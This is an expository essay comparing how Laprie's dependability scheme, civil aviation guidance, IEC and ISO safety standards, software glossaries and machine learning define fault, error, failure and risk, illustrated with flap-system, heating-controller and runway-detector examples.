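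A common way to tolerate mistakes is to make redundant parts different from each other, but the difference has to suit the mistake. Using two compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions, protects against a mistake in one compiler but not against a mistake in the source code. If two teams write separate programs from the same wrong requirement, both may implement it perfectly, even if one team receives it as a diagram. For mistakes in requirements, the specialists recommend a backup that performs a different and preferably simpler function, perhaps with fewer sensors. They also prefer monitors that watch a whole system or aircraft, since these usually catch more kinds of mistake than a check inside one small function.

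Every monitor and backup also makes a system more complex, and developers can make mistakes in the monitor too. The specialists think the added risk is usually small compared with the risk from the complexity a modern flight-control system already has. They call the assessment of error tolerance "inherently subjective", and after more than three years of meetings they had no definite test for when a design is tolerant enough. They advise manufacturers to show the analysis to the regulator early, while the design is still easy to change.

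Laprie's scheme can express the same division, since it separates development faults from physical faults. It recommends using different designs to guard against development faults and extra copies of the same design to guard against physical faults. Aviation practice is therefore good evidence that the division is useful, but not that "error" and "failure" are the best names for the two categories.

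### The flap example

The authorities illustrate their method with an imaginary flap system. Flaps are wing panels that pilots extend for take-off and landing so that the aircraft can fly more slowly. The system's electronic control unit has two lanes, each with its own processor. The flap motor runs only if the command lane signals it to run and the monitor lane enables it. The lanes also send separate signals to the flap brakes. A random breakdown in one lane should therefore not be able to move the flaps.

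The example lists five catastrophic failure conditions, including flaps that extend without a command and flaps that extend unevenly. The specialists give the most detail on a loss of flaps without a warning. Pilots who do not know that they have no flaps may slow down too much instead of preparing for a faster landing.

To study a failure condition, safety engineers normally draw a fault tree. They put the failure condition at the top and work down through the design to find everything that could cause it. Stewart and colleagues found that this analysis typically stops at the system level and leaves the details of the software largely unexplored. In their example, the authorities add a second tree, which the specialists call an "error fault tree". It contains only development errors and no probabilities.

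The event at the top of the example tree occurs only if the flaps stop working and the warning also does not appear. The tree divides the loss of the flaps into problems with the motor control, the brake release and the position of the flap lever. It then divides the motor control problems into a wrong requirement, a missing command from the command lane and a missing enable signal from the monitor lane. A mistake in the command lane's software, processor or input/output chip can cause the missing command.

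The engineers then list the combinations of events that would produce the failure condition. For each combination, they ask whether one mistake could cause all of its events. Four of the worked cases show how the answers vary. The first three concern the loss of flaps without a warning, and the last, wrong flap position data.

| What goes wrong | Could one mistake cause both? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
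| A wrong requirement stops the motor, and a wrong requirement stops the crew alert | Unlikely: the systems have different functions and suppliers | Acceptable |
| Command-lane software does not release the brakes, and monitor-lane software does not report the problem | Unlikely: the functions, software development and processors are separate | Acceptable |
| The monitor lane does not enable the brake release, and its check for unresponsive flaps does not work | Yes: the same processor performs both functions | Not acceptable |
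| The input/output chips in both lanes send out a wrong flap position | Yes: the chips are identical | Acceptable, because the receiving system can detect the wrong value |

In the third case, two separate safeguards turn out to depend on one processor. A mistake in the processor's design could both stop the flaps and disable the check that should reveal the problem. The engineers would have to change the architecture or add another protection.

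The identical chips in the fourth case would rarely break in the same hour, but a design mistake affects both at once. The example is still acceptable because the flap position is sent with a check code. If a chip alters the position, the code no longer matches, and the flight-control system discards the value and uses a safe default. This presumably works because the software calculates the code before the chip handles the data.

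Some parts need no protection against mistakes. The sensors on the flap lever are simple enough for engineers to test completely. The system also uses a standard data connection, ARINC 429, which the example justifies by its long service on another aircraft. The specialists are wary of both arguments. Manufacturers have to demonstrate that a part is simple, and they should not divide a complicated system into pieces and call each one simple, because many mistakes are in the connections between pieces.

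The wording is not entirely consistent even in this example. The monitor lane's "fault reporting" function presumably reports broken parts as well as the effects of design mistakes, so "fault" here would be closer to its 1996 meaning.

### Matching the aviation terms to Laprie's

Both Laprie's vocabulary and civil aviation's can describe the heating controller from Laprie's account. Its programmer wrote a routine that always divides the sum of the temperature readings by four, even when one of the four sensors has dropped out.

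| What happens | Laprie | Civil aviation |
|---|---|---|
| The programmer assumes four readings and writes the wrong divisor | The programmer's error, then the programmer's failure | Aviation error |
| The wrong divisor stays in the program | Dormant fault | Aviation error remaining in the design |
| A sensor drops out, and the routine calculates 15 degrees when it should get 20 | The fault becomes active and produces an error | Aviation fault |
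| The routine passes 15 to the rest of the controller | Failure of the routine, and a fault in the controller | Aviation fault, or aviation failure of the routine |
| The controller lights the boiler in a warm room | Failure of the controller | Aviation failure |
| The people in the room are too hot | Consequence of the failure | Failure condition |

An aviation error that remains in a design is roughly what Laprie's school calls a dormant fault, and the conditions that bring it out are the activation pattern. *Characterizing the Identity of Model-based Safety Assessment* (2022) divides the school's account into two processes, one that activates a fault and one that leads to its effects. It adds that several causal factors may all be needed to activate a fault. The authorities describe the same sequence of a hidden flaw, a set of conditions and then the consequences.

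The aviation term "development error" is less exact about the flaw than Laprie's terms. The authorities define a development error as a mistake, which is something a person does, but they also describe development errors as present in the certified design. Laprie's school separates the programmer's act from the wrong instruction it leaves in the program. The distinction is useful because training can prevent the act, while tests and reviews can find the instruction.

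An aviation fault can be either an error or a component failure in Laprie's terms. Laprie's school distinguishes between 15 in the routine's memory and 15 delivered to the rest of the controller. The routine can still correct the value before delivering it, but afterwards another component has to deal with it. The aviation definition covers both cases with the phrase "undesired behavior or effect". That is probably detailed enough for a regulator, who mainly cares about the effect on the aircraft, but an engineer deciding where to put an error check needs Laprie's finer distinction.

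Failure is the closest match of the three terms, since both definitions describe an event and compare what a system does with what somebody intended. But Laprie's labels change as an engineer looks at larger systems. When the JetBlue A320's flight computer apparently sent a wrong command to the elevators, the computer's failure was, in Laprie's terms, a fault in the aircraft. An aviation engineer looking at the whole aircraft would still call the wrong command a failure, and would call its effect on the aircraft and the people on board a failure condition.

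The aviation term "failure condition" has no single counterpart in Laprie's scheme. Laprie's school grades failures by the severity of their consequences, whereas aviation engineers grade the effects under stated circumstances. For example, aviation engineers treat loss of flaps with a warning and loss of flaps without one as separate failure conditions, which Laprie's school would call a signalled and an unsignalled failure.

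### Breakdowns, outside events and sabotage

Delseny and colleagues observed that definitions of fault and error vary between fields but agree that both are more or less direct causes of a system failure. In aviation, this holds for failures that begin with a mistake. But a worn-out camera can stop working even though everybody did their job properly, and in aviation terms this is a failure with no error or fault before it. Laprie's chain also covers failures that don't begin with a mistake. In this case, the physical wear is the fault, the wrong state it causes in the camera's circuits is the error, and the failure occurs when the camera stops delivering images.

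The seized backup pump also causes confusion. An aviation engineer would call it a latent aviation failure. If the system is the whole hydraulic supply, an engineer who follows Laprie would call the seized pump a dormant fault, since it does no harm until the main pump stops. The same engineer would also use "dormant fault" for a design mistake that affects every pump of that model. Aviation engineers keep the two cases apart because a mechanic who tests the backup pump can find that it has seized, but may see nothing unusual in a pump that works as designed when the design itself is wrong.

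Crew mistakes also depart from the usual aviation sequence. If a pilot selects the wrong flap setting and the flaps move to it, there has been an aviation error but no fault or failure, because the equipment worked as intended. The effect on the aircraft can still be serious, and under the FAA's definition an aviation error can directly cause a failure condition. In Laprie's scheme, the pilot's mistake is a human-made fault that comes from outside the equipment during operation.

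In aviation, lightning, ice, gusts and birds are "external events", a separate category for events whose origin is distinct from the aircraft. Laprie's school calls them external faults. *The landscape of software failure cause models* objected that this makes "fault" too broad, a problem the aviation vocabulary avoids. In the A320 case, the suspected cosmic ray would be an external event, although the FAA's examples do not mention radiation. If the software should have guarded against it, the missing protection would be an error in the aviation sense.

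The bit that the particle probably flipped is an error in Laprie's terms, but it is harder to name in the aviation terms. The flip happened inside the computer, so it was not an external event. A particle caused it directly, so calling it the manifestation of a mistake would be a stretch. If the computer had corrected the bit in time, there would have been no failure in the aviation sense.

The FAA's definition of an external event excludes sabotage and similar intentional acts. These acts are not aviation errors either, because they are not mistakes or omissions. Manufacturers have to consider them under other requirements. The four authorities mention a separate rule about whether an aircraft's systems would survive an explosive device, and the FAA's circular lists standards on airworthiness security. Suppose one programmer plants code that disables the flap motor on a certain date, and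 another accidentally writes code with the same effect. The aircraft would behave identically, and Laprie's school would call both pieces of code faults, one malicious and one not. In civil aviation, only the accidental code is an aviation error, and the planted code falls under the security standards.

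## Electrical, road-vehicle and software standards

Electrical engineers often use "failure" for the moment when a device stops working and "fault" for the condition it is in afterwards, so the failure comes before the fault.

The dictionary for electrical standards is the International Electrotechnical Vocabulary, which has about 20,000 entries. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes it free online as Electropedia. The part on dependability, IEC's *International electrotechnical vocabulary* (2015), replaced a 1990 version and was meant to reflect how people in the field currently used the words. It is a horizontal standard, meant to keep the IEC's many other standards consistent. The British Standards Institution lists the 2015 vocabulary as current but under review.

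### Failure as an event and fault as a state

Electropedia's *failure* (2017) repeats the 2015 definition of failure as "loss of ability to perform as required". Electropedia's *fault* (2015) defines a fault as an "inability to perform as required, due to an internal state". If one of the heating controller's temperature sensors burns out, the burning out is a failure, which is momentary. The sensor then has a fault until somebody replaces it.

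Laprie's school also treats failure as an event, but it calls the period afterwards an outage and uses "fault" for the cause. A fault therefore comes before the failure in Laprie's vocabulary and after it in the other.

People need separate names for the event and the state because they often discover the state long after the event. Rausand, in *System Reliability Theory*, notes that a failure may be impossible to observe when it happens, for example if a function deteriorates slowly or nobody is using it. In the electrical vocabulary, the seized backup pump failed on the day it seized and has had a fault ever since. A mechanic who tests the pump finds the fault but can only guess when the failure happened.

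Even in this vocabulary, a fault can come before a failure. According to a note in Electropedia, a fault can also result from a deficiency in specification, design, manufacture or maintenance. The heating controller's averaging routine, which divides by four even when only three sensors return readings, has had such a fault since the programmer wrote it. The process industry's definitions, which Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* goes through note by note, include both orders. One note describes a failure as an event that results in a fault state, and the next describes a latent fault that causes a failure under particular circumstances.

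### Whether software can lose an ability

The older definition of failure was "termination of the ability of an item to perform a required function". A note added that this concept did not apply to items consisting only of software.

The note includes no reason, but a fairly obvious one is that a sensor that burns out loses an ability it had, whereas the averaging routine never had the ability to average three readings. The program is the same on the day it returns 15 degrees instead of 20 as it was the day before, so it has lost nothing.

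The 2015 edition includes software. Electropedia's *software failure* (2015) defines the term as a "failure that is a manifestation of a dormant software fault". The failure will recur until somebody removes the fault. As in Laprie's definitions, the fault comes before the failure, and the entry also uses his word "dormant". It fits awkwardly with the general definition of failure, because that definition still describes a loss, although its wording changed from "perform a required function" to "perform as required".

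The old exclusion also survives in the same vocabulary's part on lighting, where Electropedia's *failure* (2020) has the older definition and the note about software. CIE's *failure*, in the glossary of the International Commission on Illumination, has both too. A search of Electropedia for "failure" can therefore return a 2020 entry that excludes pure software from the concept and a 2015 entry that explains what a software failure is.

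The runway detector's trained network is software, so under the 2020 entry it cannot fail, no matter what it misses. Under the 2015 entries it can fail, but only if it contains a software fault, and somebody would have to identify that fault.

The vocabulary's definition of error is closer to Laprie's. Electropedia's *error* (2024) defines an error as a discrepancy between a computed, observed or measured value and the "true, specified or theoretically correct" one. A component's failure or the activation of a systematic fault can cause an error, as both can in Laprie's chain. A separate entry, Electropedia's *human error* (2015), covers mistakes by people, such as misreading a value or leaving out a required action.

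The 15 in the averaging routine's memory is an error under both Laprie's definition and the IEC's. But the IEC's definition allows a value to be compared with the true value or the specified one, and these can differ. If the specification had required the routine to divide by four every time, 15 would match the specified value but not the true one.

### IEC 61508 and the two sides of a broken part

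The IEC's main safety standard, IEC 61508, uses "fault" differently from the IEC's vocabulary. *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), as the standard is titled, covers equipment that performs safety functions, such as a controller that closes a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Committees in particular industries can also base their own standards on it.

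The OPC Foundation, an industrial automation organisation, quotes the 2010 definition of a fault as an "abnormal condition that may cause a reduction in, or loss of," a unit's capability to perform a required function. This makes a fault a possible cause of the loss, whereas the electrical vocabulary defined it as the inability itself. The OPC Foundation also quotes the definition of a failure, which is either the end of the ability or "operation of a functional unit in any way other than as required". The second option covers software, so the averaging routine fails when it delivers 15, whether or not it could ever have delivered 20.

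The committee knew about the conflict with the vocabulary. A December 1997 draft of the standard's definitions, IEC (1997), explains it with a diagram of a unit inside a larger unit, like a sensor inside the heating controller. Something causes an error in the sensor. If nothing corrects or circumvents the error, the sensor may fail, and is then in a state where it can no longer do its job. That state may appear as an error in the controller, which may fail in turn.

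The sensor's broken state, "Entity X" in the draft, is therefore both the result of the sensor's failure and the cause of the controller's. It is a fault in the electrical vocabulary because it is a state, and in IEC 61508 because it is a cause. Laprie's loop has the same structure, since a component's failure is a fault in the system that contains it. For parts that break, the definitions mostly differ in whether "fault" describes the broken state as the result of one failure or as the cause of another.

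The vocabularies differ more over external causes. The 1997 draft says that an external event such as lightning or electrostatic noise, "rather than" an internal fault, may cause a failure, whereas Laprie's school classes lightning as an external fault.

### Random and systematic failures

IEC 61508 divides failures into those caused by hardware degradation and those caused by a mistake. It defines a random hardware failure as one that occurs at a random time and results from one or more possible degradation mechanisms in the hardware. The 1997 draft attributes the predictable rate of such failures to manufacturing tolerances, which make similar components wear out after different times in operation.

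A systematic failure has a deterministic link to its cause, and eliminating that cause requires a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures, documentation or something similar. The draft adds that ordinary repairs usually do not remove the cause, and that an engineer can bring about the failure by simulating the cause. For example, if a technician replaced the heating controller's circuit board with an identical one, unplugging a sensor would still produce the wrong average.

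The draft also includes the mathematics of failures that occur together. If A and B are failures of two channels, they are dependent when

P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B).

Suppose two copies of the averaging routine read the same four temperature sensors, and one sensor is missing during one hour in every 1,000. Both copies go wrong in exactly those hours, so adding the second copy doesn't make wrong results any less frequent. If the copies went wrong independently, both would be wrong in only one hour in a million.

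This division is similar to Laprie's distinction between physical faults and development faults, but IEC 61508 classifies failures, whereas Laprie classifies their causes. Engineers do not always distinguish failures from faults. Lundteigen and Rausand's teaching slides, *Failures and Failure Classification*, use the heading "Random Hardware Failures (Faults)". An ILO Encyclopaedia article by a former chair of the IEC's working group on functional safety gives "errors made in the specification and design" as an example of systematic faults. IEC 61508 itself defines an error as a discrepancy in a value, and uses "human error" for a person's mistake.

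The definition of random hardware failure also has a gap. Morgan (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, gives the example of stray photons that change a bit in memory. The event is physically random, but the hardware has not degraded in the normal sense of the word. The JetBlue A320's probable bit flip would raise the same problem. Morgan also asks how anyone could eliminate a systematic failure by documenting it. That objection seems weaker, because the definition refers to modifying the documentation. If a maintenance manual tells mechanics to fit a valve backwards, correcting the manual eliminates the failure.

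IEC 61508 sets numerical targets for safety functions. The strictest target it allows for a single system that runs continuously is an average of 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour. For a system that acts only rarely, the limit is a 10⁻⁵ probability of failing dangerously when needed. The IEC describes these limits as what relatively complex systems can currently achieve, and says simple ones may do better.

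According to the standard, nobody can, in general, put a probability on systematic failures. A manufacturer that has followed all the requirements, including those for avoiding and controlling mistakes, may still claim that a safety function meets its numerical target. A claim of 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour therefore rests partly on a calculation about wear and partly on a judgement that the design work was good enough. That is a reasonable way to run a certification scheme, but the figure is not a measured failure rate for the software.

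### The third edition of IEC 61508

The 61508 Association expects a new edition of IEC 61508 to be available in early 2027, as reported in its *Standards Development*. Voting on the first part closed on 13 November 2026. The February 2025 draft of the definitions (IEC, 2025) adds terms for artificial intelligence, which it treats as a class of software technology. It also changes the definition of "human error" from an action with an unintended result to a discrepancy between what somebody did and what they intended or should have done. The IEC's electrical vocabulary uses the same wording, so the draft brings the two documents closer on this term.

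The new edition will contain little about how to make a trained model safe. According to the summary of changes in IEC (2026), the first part clarifies how AI fits into the scope, limits the related requirements to the analysis of hazards and risks, and refers readers to guidance elsewhere. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from a British engineering institution, explains that developers build AI with methods very different from those that conventional safety standards recommend, so they cannot show in the usual way that it complies with accepted good practice. The guide proposes using other kinds of safety argument alongside the existing standards.

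### Road vehicles and railways

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to the electronics in road vehicles. It orders the three terms much as Laprie does. A fault is an abnormal condition that can cause a failure, an error is a discrepancy between an actual value and the correct one, and a failure occurs when the manifestation of a fault ends an intended behaviour.

Suppose a solder joint in an electric steering controller cracks. The crack is a fault. It causes the controller to store a wrong value for the force on the steering wheel, which is an error. The steering then stops assisting the driver, which is a failure. An engineer who follows Laprie could label all three the same way.

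The two schemes also connect levels of a system in similar ways. FAME's *Fault* (2025), an entry in a European project's glossary for automated driving, cites ISO 26262 for the point that a subsystem in an error state could result in a fault for the system. Laprie's school would add the subsystem's failure as a step in between, since the subsystem has to fail before it affects anything outside itself. Aviation engineers may misread the term "item" in ISO 26262, where it means a whole system or set of systems that performs a vehicle function, because in aviation it means a single piece of hardware or software.

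ISO 26262 also deals better with Morgan's stray photons. It describes a random hardware failure as one that can occur unpredictably during the hardware's lifetime and follows a probability distribution, with no mention of degradation. FAME lists permanent, intermittent and transient faults, "especially soft errors", which are flipped bits that leave the hardware undamaged. (Here the name for a kind of fault contains the word "error".)

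An intermittent fault comes and goes. It may come from a component that is about to break or from a design with irregular timing, so it does not necessarily mean that a part is wearing out.

The railway definition of a fault is the closest to Laprie's, because both define a fault by the error it may cause. Electropedia's *fault* (2017) defines it as an "abnormal condition that could lead to an error in a system", and ERA's *Fault* (2023), in the glossary for Europe's train control system, uses the same wording. In the railway definition, a fault can also be random or systematic, whereas IEC 61508 applies those words to failures.

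### Harm when nothing is broken

IEC 61508, ISO 26262 and the railway standards all define a fault as an abnormal condition. Laprie's definition does not require abnormality, and this difference matters for cars that rely on cameras, radar and trained neural networks.

In a hypothetical example, a car brakes automatically when its radar detects an obstacle. Where the road dips before a metal footbridge, the radar picks up a strong reflection from the bridge, and the software classifies it as a stationary vehicle. The car brakes hard with a lorry close behind. The radar works as well as it did when new, and the software matches its specification. Nothing is in an abnormal condition, so an engineer looking for ISO 26262 faults could find none.

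ISO 21448, whose first full edition appeared in 2022, covers cases like this. Its subject is the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). It uses the term "functional insufficiency" for either an inadequate specification, such as one that omits what the car should do about low bridges, or a performance limit of the technology, such as a radar's inability to measure an object's height accurately.

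A functional insufficiency does no harm until the car meets a triggering condition, a specific condition in a driving situation that sets off the hazardous behaviour. Here the triggering condition is the combination of the dip and the metal bridge. ISO 21448 also covers insufficiencies that leave a car unable to prevent, or to detect and mitigate, reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as when a driver stops watching the road because the car seems to be steering well.

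The standard requires different work from fault analysis. It divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. Engineers try to make the known hazardous scenarios safe and search for the unknown hazardous ones, for instance by driving test cars and running simulations. The unknown ones are harder to deal with because nobody can show directly that none are left.

Keeping this work separate makes practical sense. Replacing the radar with an identical unit would not help, nor would checking the software against its specification again. The manufacturer needs a better sensor, a second kind of sensor, a new requirement or a restriction on where the function operates. Some limits are also part of the technology. All cameras perform worse in fog, and it would be odd to call them all faulty for that reason.

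### Whether Laprie's faults already cover it

Laprie's scheme covers inadequate specifications. His school judges a failure against the system's function, so a braking system that stops a car for a footbridge has failed even if the specification never mentioned bridges. The omission is a development fault that somebody made without malice, and the dip and the bridge form the activation pattern. ISO 21448's two terms therefore correspond to "development fault" and "activation pattern", which Laprie's school already had.

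Performance limits take more care to classify. If the designers knew that the radar measured height badly and chose it to save money, their choice was a deliberate, non-malicious development fault in Laprie's scheme. If they did not know, the fault was non-deliberate. Either way, a decision during development left the braking system unable to do what its makers intended.

A limit that the manufacturer has openly accepted is different. Suppose the manufacturer states that a camera-based braking function does not work in fog, and a driver relies on it in fog. If braking in fog is not part of the system's function, the system has not failed and the camera's limit is not a fault. Laprie's school would treat the driver's mistake as an external fault in the larger system of car and driver. Under ISO 21448, attention would return to the manufacturer, who could probably have foreseen the driver's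 behaviour and might have made the function switch itself off.

Laprie's scheme can describe nearly everything that ISO 21448 covers. The car industry needed another category, "functional insufficiency", mainly because ISO 26262 had limited faults to abnormal conditions. The category is still useful, because an engineer who has only the word "fault" may well look for broken parts and departures from the specification, and a car can be dangerous without either. But functional insufficiency is a category of cause, and it does not require a new account of how causes lead to harm.

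### The terms for AI in cars

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies both road-vehicle standards to AI. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", needs less formal agreement than a full international standard. ISO/PAS 8800 calls a part of the vehicle's system that relies on AI an "AI element", and it deals with three sources of unsafe behaviour in such an element: output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors.

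An output insufficiency, an idea from ISO 21448, is the effect, at the level of one element, of a functional insufficiency that a triggering condition has activated. The other two sources follow ISO 26262's division, although ISO/PAS 8800 uses "errors" where ISO 26262 would usually use "failures".

A network that should draw boxes around pedestrians could miss the same person for any of these reasons:

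| Why the box is missing | Source of the unsafe behaviour | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The training images included few people in dark clothes at dusk | Output insufficiency | More suitable images and new training |
| A programmer's conversion tool rounded the network's parameters wrongly before installation | Systematic error | Correcting the tool and installing the network again |
| A particle flipped a bit in the chip that runs the network | Random hardware error | Error-correcting memory or a second calculation |

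The software that receives the boxes cannot distinguish these cases, because the output is the same in each. The people repairing the car need to distinguish them, because retraining the network would not help if the conversion tool then damaged the new parameters too.

For Laprie's school, all three are failures of the detector, caused by different faults. The flipped bit is an error, and the particle that flipped it is an external fault. The mistake in the conversion tool is a development fault, and the poor choice of images probably is too. ISO/PAS 8800's separate name for the first row has the advantage that engineers can use it before they agree on exactly what is wrong inside the network.

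### The software engineers' vocabulary

Software engineers have had several meanings of "error" to choose from since at least 1990. The IEEE's glossary of that year, IEEE 610.12, listed four. A note recognised that people used all of them and described one way to give each its own word:

| Meaning of "error" in the 1990 glossary | Word in the note | In the heating controller | Laprie |
|---|---|---|---|
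| A human action that produces an incorrect result | Mistake | The programmer writes the wrong divisor | The programmer's failure |
| An incorrect step, process or data definition | Fault | The program divides by four | Fault |
| A difference between a computed value and the correct one | Error | The routine calculates 15 when it should get 20 | Error |
| An incorrect result | Failure | The routine delivers 15 | Failure |

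An engineer who followed the note would have Laprie's three terms plus a separate word for the human mistake, which is arguably an improvement. But it was only a note, and the glossary kept all four meanings.

Simple translations between the IEEE's vocabulary and Laprie's are unreliable because the IEEE's "error" has more than one meaning. The survey *The landscape of software failure cause models* equates it with Laprie's "fault". That is right for an incorrect step in a program, but an IEEE "error" can also be a wrong value, which Laprie calls an error too. Researchers in the survey's sample use these words loosely, writing "flaw", "error", "defect" or "bug" for what Laprie's school calls a fault.

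The glossary's successor is ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, a joint vocabulary for systems and software engineering whose second edition dates from 2017. It collects definitions from many other standards and numbers them under each word, so it records disagreements without settling them. Its definitions of error include a human action that produces an incorrect result and an erroneous state of the system. One definition of fault is a "manifestation of an error in software".

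When "error" means a human mistake, the order is error, fault, failure, as in civil aviation. The aviation definition of a fault even uses the word "manifestation", but the two definitions refer to different things. In the software vocabulary, the fault is the wrong line of code that results from the programmer's mistake, even if that line never runs. In aviation, the fault is the undesired behaviour that appears when the line runs. A software engineer, like Laprie's followers, would therefore say that the heating controller had a fault last summer, when all four sensors were working. An avionics engineer could disagree, even though both engineers put error before fault.

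"Failure" has changed meaning too. IBM's *Term Definition* (2006) quotes the 1990 glossary, which defines "failure" as the inability of a system or component to do its required job to the specified standard of performance. The OPC Foundation reports that the electrical vocabulary of the same year defined a "fault" as a state of inability to perform a required function, which is almost the same as the other standards body's definition of "failure".

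Software engineers later moved towards treating failure as an event. *Failure (glossary)*, in the systems engineering reference work SEBoK, quotes a 2009 ISO, IEC and IEEE definition of failure as an event in which a system or component does not perform a required function within specified limits. Laprie's school would accept most of this definition, but not the limits, because somebody has to specify them. The same page also quotes INCOSE, the systems engineers' professional body, which says that a part fails when it does not perform "as required by its specification", so the car that braked for the footbridge did not fail by INCOSE's definition.

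## Error in machine learning, and one wrong output in every vocabulary

In machine learning, an error is usually a number that measures the difference between a model's output and the right answer, either for one example or on average over many. The IEC's electrical vocabulary comes closest to this, defining an error as a discrepancy between a computed value and the true one. But machine learning specialists mostly quote averages over thousands of examples, and an average is a different kind of thing from a wrong value in a computer's memory.

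### Loss and risk

Suppose a simplified runway detector outputs a single number, the horizontal position of the middle of the runway in the image, in pixels. Its developers test it on four images:

| Image | Right answer | Output | Difference | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 102 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 200 | 199 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 300 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 400 | 391 | 9 | 81 |
| Average | | | 3 | 21.5 |

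The difference in each row is the prediction error. A loss function, written L, turns it into a penalty. Delseny and colleagues list three common choices: the size of the difference, its square, or simply 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The average penalty over n examples is the empirical risk:

R̂(h) = (1/n) × [L(h(x₁), u₁) + L(h(x₂), u₂) + … + L(h(xₙ), uₙ)]

Here h is the model, x is an image and u is the right answer. For the four images, the empirical risk is 3 with the first loss and 21.5 with the second. It is 0.25 with the third loss if the developers count an answer as wrong only when it is more than five pixels off. The outputs are the same in all three calculations, so a figure for the detector's "error" means little without the loss function.

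Developers care most about images the detector has not yet seen. The risk, or expected loss, is the average penalty over every image and answer the detector might meet, weighted by how likely each one is:

R(h) = E[L(h(x), u)]

Suppose 90 per cent of approaches are in clear air, where the detector misses 1 runway in 100, and 10 per cent are in light haze, where it misses 20 in 100. With a loss of 1 for a missed runway and 0 for a found one, the risk is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.029. If the developers tested the detector only on clear images, they would get an empirical risk of about 0.01 and underestimate the true risk by a factor of nearly three.

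Nobody can calculate the risk exactly, because nobody knows how likely every possible image is. Only the empirical risk can be measured, and it is a good approximation if the examples are independent and come from the same distribution as the images the detector will process in service.

This "risk" also differs from a safety engineer's. In aviation, risk combines an event's frequency with its severity, whereas a loss function need not take severity into account. In Delseny and colleagues' example of a car's pedestrian detector, the usual loss functions penalise a missed pedestrian, who may be hit, no more than a false alarm that makes the car brake needlessly.

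Developers can change the penalties. Suppose detector A misses 2 runways and gives 30 false alarms, and detector B misses 10 and gives 5. B has fewer wrong answers, 15 against 32. But if a missed runway counts 20 times as much as a false alarm, A scores 70 and B scores 205, so A is better. The white paper discusses a proposal to use the harm from each wrong prediction as the loss, which would make the risk an expected amount of harm. That is closer to what safety engineers mean by risk, but a single average can still be low when a rare outcome is catastrophic and most outcomes are harmless. Aviation avoids this by setting a separate limit for each level of severity.

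### Approximation, estimation and optimisation error

Some wrong predictions are unavoidable. For example, if haze hides the runway completely, two images may look identical even though the runway is in a different place in each. The lowest risk any predictor could achieve is called the Bayes risk, R*. Theorists divide the rest of a model's risk into three parts and also call each part an error.

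Let h* be the best function in the family the developers chose, such as all networks of a certain size and layout. Let ĥ be the function in that family that fits the training examples best, and h′ the one that training actually finds. Then:

R(h′) − R* = [R(h*) − R*] + [R(ĥ) − R(h*)] + [R(h′) − R(ĥ)]

The first bracket is the approximation error, the second the estimation error and the third the optimisation error. Suppose the four risks for the runway detector, from R* to R(h′), are 0.005, 0.010, 0.025 and 0.029. The approximation error is then 0.005, perhaps because the network is too small to represent every kind of runway. The estimation error is 0.015, because the training images are only a sample and may include too little haze. The optimisation error is 0.004, because the search for parameters stopped before it reached the best fit.

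Reducing one of these errors can increase another. *Stochastic, Distributed and Federated Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017) explains that a larger family of functions lowers the approximation error but can raise the estimation error, because the model may fit accidental details of the training examples. More examples lower the estimation error, but reaching the same optimisation error then usually takes more computation. *Stability and Convergence Trade-off of Iterative Optimization Algorithms* (2018) credits Bousquet and Bottou with pointing out in 2008 that including the optimisation error lets theorists analyse methods that find the best fit only approximately.

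Definitions of optimisation error vary. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) measures it by the gap in empirical risk, which can never be negative. The third bracket in the formula above can be negative, because a model that fits the training examples slightly worse sometimes does better on new images.

### Numbers and states

An error in Laprie's sense is part of a system's state at a particular time, like the 15 in the heating controller's memory. A risk of 0.029 instead describes how the detector's model would perform over many images. It is not stored anywhere in the detector, and it is the same when the aircraft is parked with its power off.

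A single prediction error is closer to Laprie's meaning, but a prediction error and an error in Laprie's sense can each occur without the other. In the four-image test, the detector's first answer is two pixels off. If the next stage can work with a two-pixel offset, the detector has delivered correct service despite its prediction error. If a particle flips a bit while the full detector is processing an image, and the score of the runway's box drops from 0.93 to 0.91, the altered score is an error in Laprie's sense. The box still passes the threshold of 0.5, so the output and its prediction error stay the same.

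Developers also need the right answer to calculate a prediction error, which they don't have during a flight. If the detector misses a runway during a real approach, it fails immediately, but nobody can count the miss in the statistics until someone labels the recording.

### The DEEL white paper's terms

The white paper by Delseny and colleagues is one of the few documents that address this clash directly. It came from a workgroup of DEEL, a French and Canadian research programme on dependable and explainable learning. The workgroup adopted Laprie's terms and warned that domain standards such as ED-135/ARP4761 might define them differently. The definitions do differ, since the white paper gives a mistake in specification, design or implementation as an example of a fault, and civil aviation calls such a mistake an error.

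The workgroup does not always distinguish "fault" from "error". For example, when comparing a model's uncertainty with the acceptable risk, they write of "faults/errors" due to that uncertainty. In their analysis of the development process, they use "fault" for a human action or choice that could affect safety, such as setting all of a network's initial parameters to zero. Laprie's school would call the resulting flaw in the network the fault and treat the developer's choice as an earlier step.

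The workgroup's footnotes distinguish the statistical "error" from Laprie's, but they don't distinguish the statistical meanings from each other. The white paper uses "generalization error" for the estimation error in one place, for the risk in another, and for the gap between performance in training and in operation in a third. In the example above, the risk is 0.029, about twice the estimation error of 0.015.

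Some of this unevenness is understandable because different subgroups wrote the chapters on the main challenges. The chapter on probability also opens with a warning that its vocabulary may be inconsistent. A footnote works well in a passage that uses only one meaning of "error", but that chapter's main argument uses several.

### Whether a model's errors are random

In a white paper, Delseny and colleagues argue that current software standards do not fit machine learning. They define two kinds of error using repeated measurements of the same quantity. The errors are random if the values differ, and systematic if the measurement gives the same wrong value every time. ISO 26262 covers both random and systematic problems in hardware but only systematic ones in software. Delseny and colleagues argue that trained models are "stochastic by nature", so they also have random errors, which the standards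 leave out.

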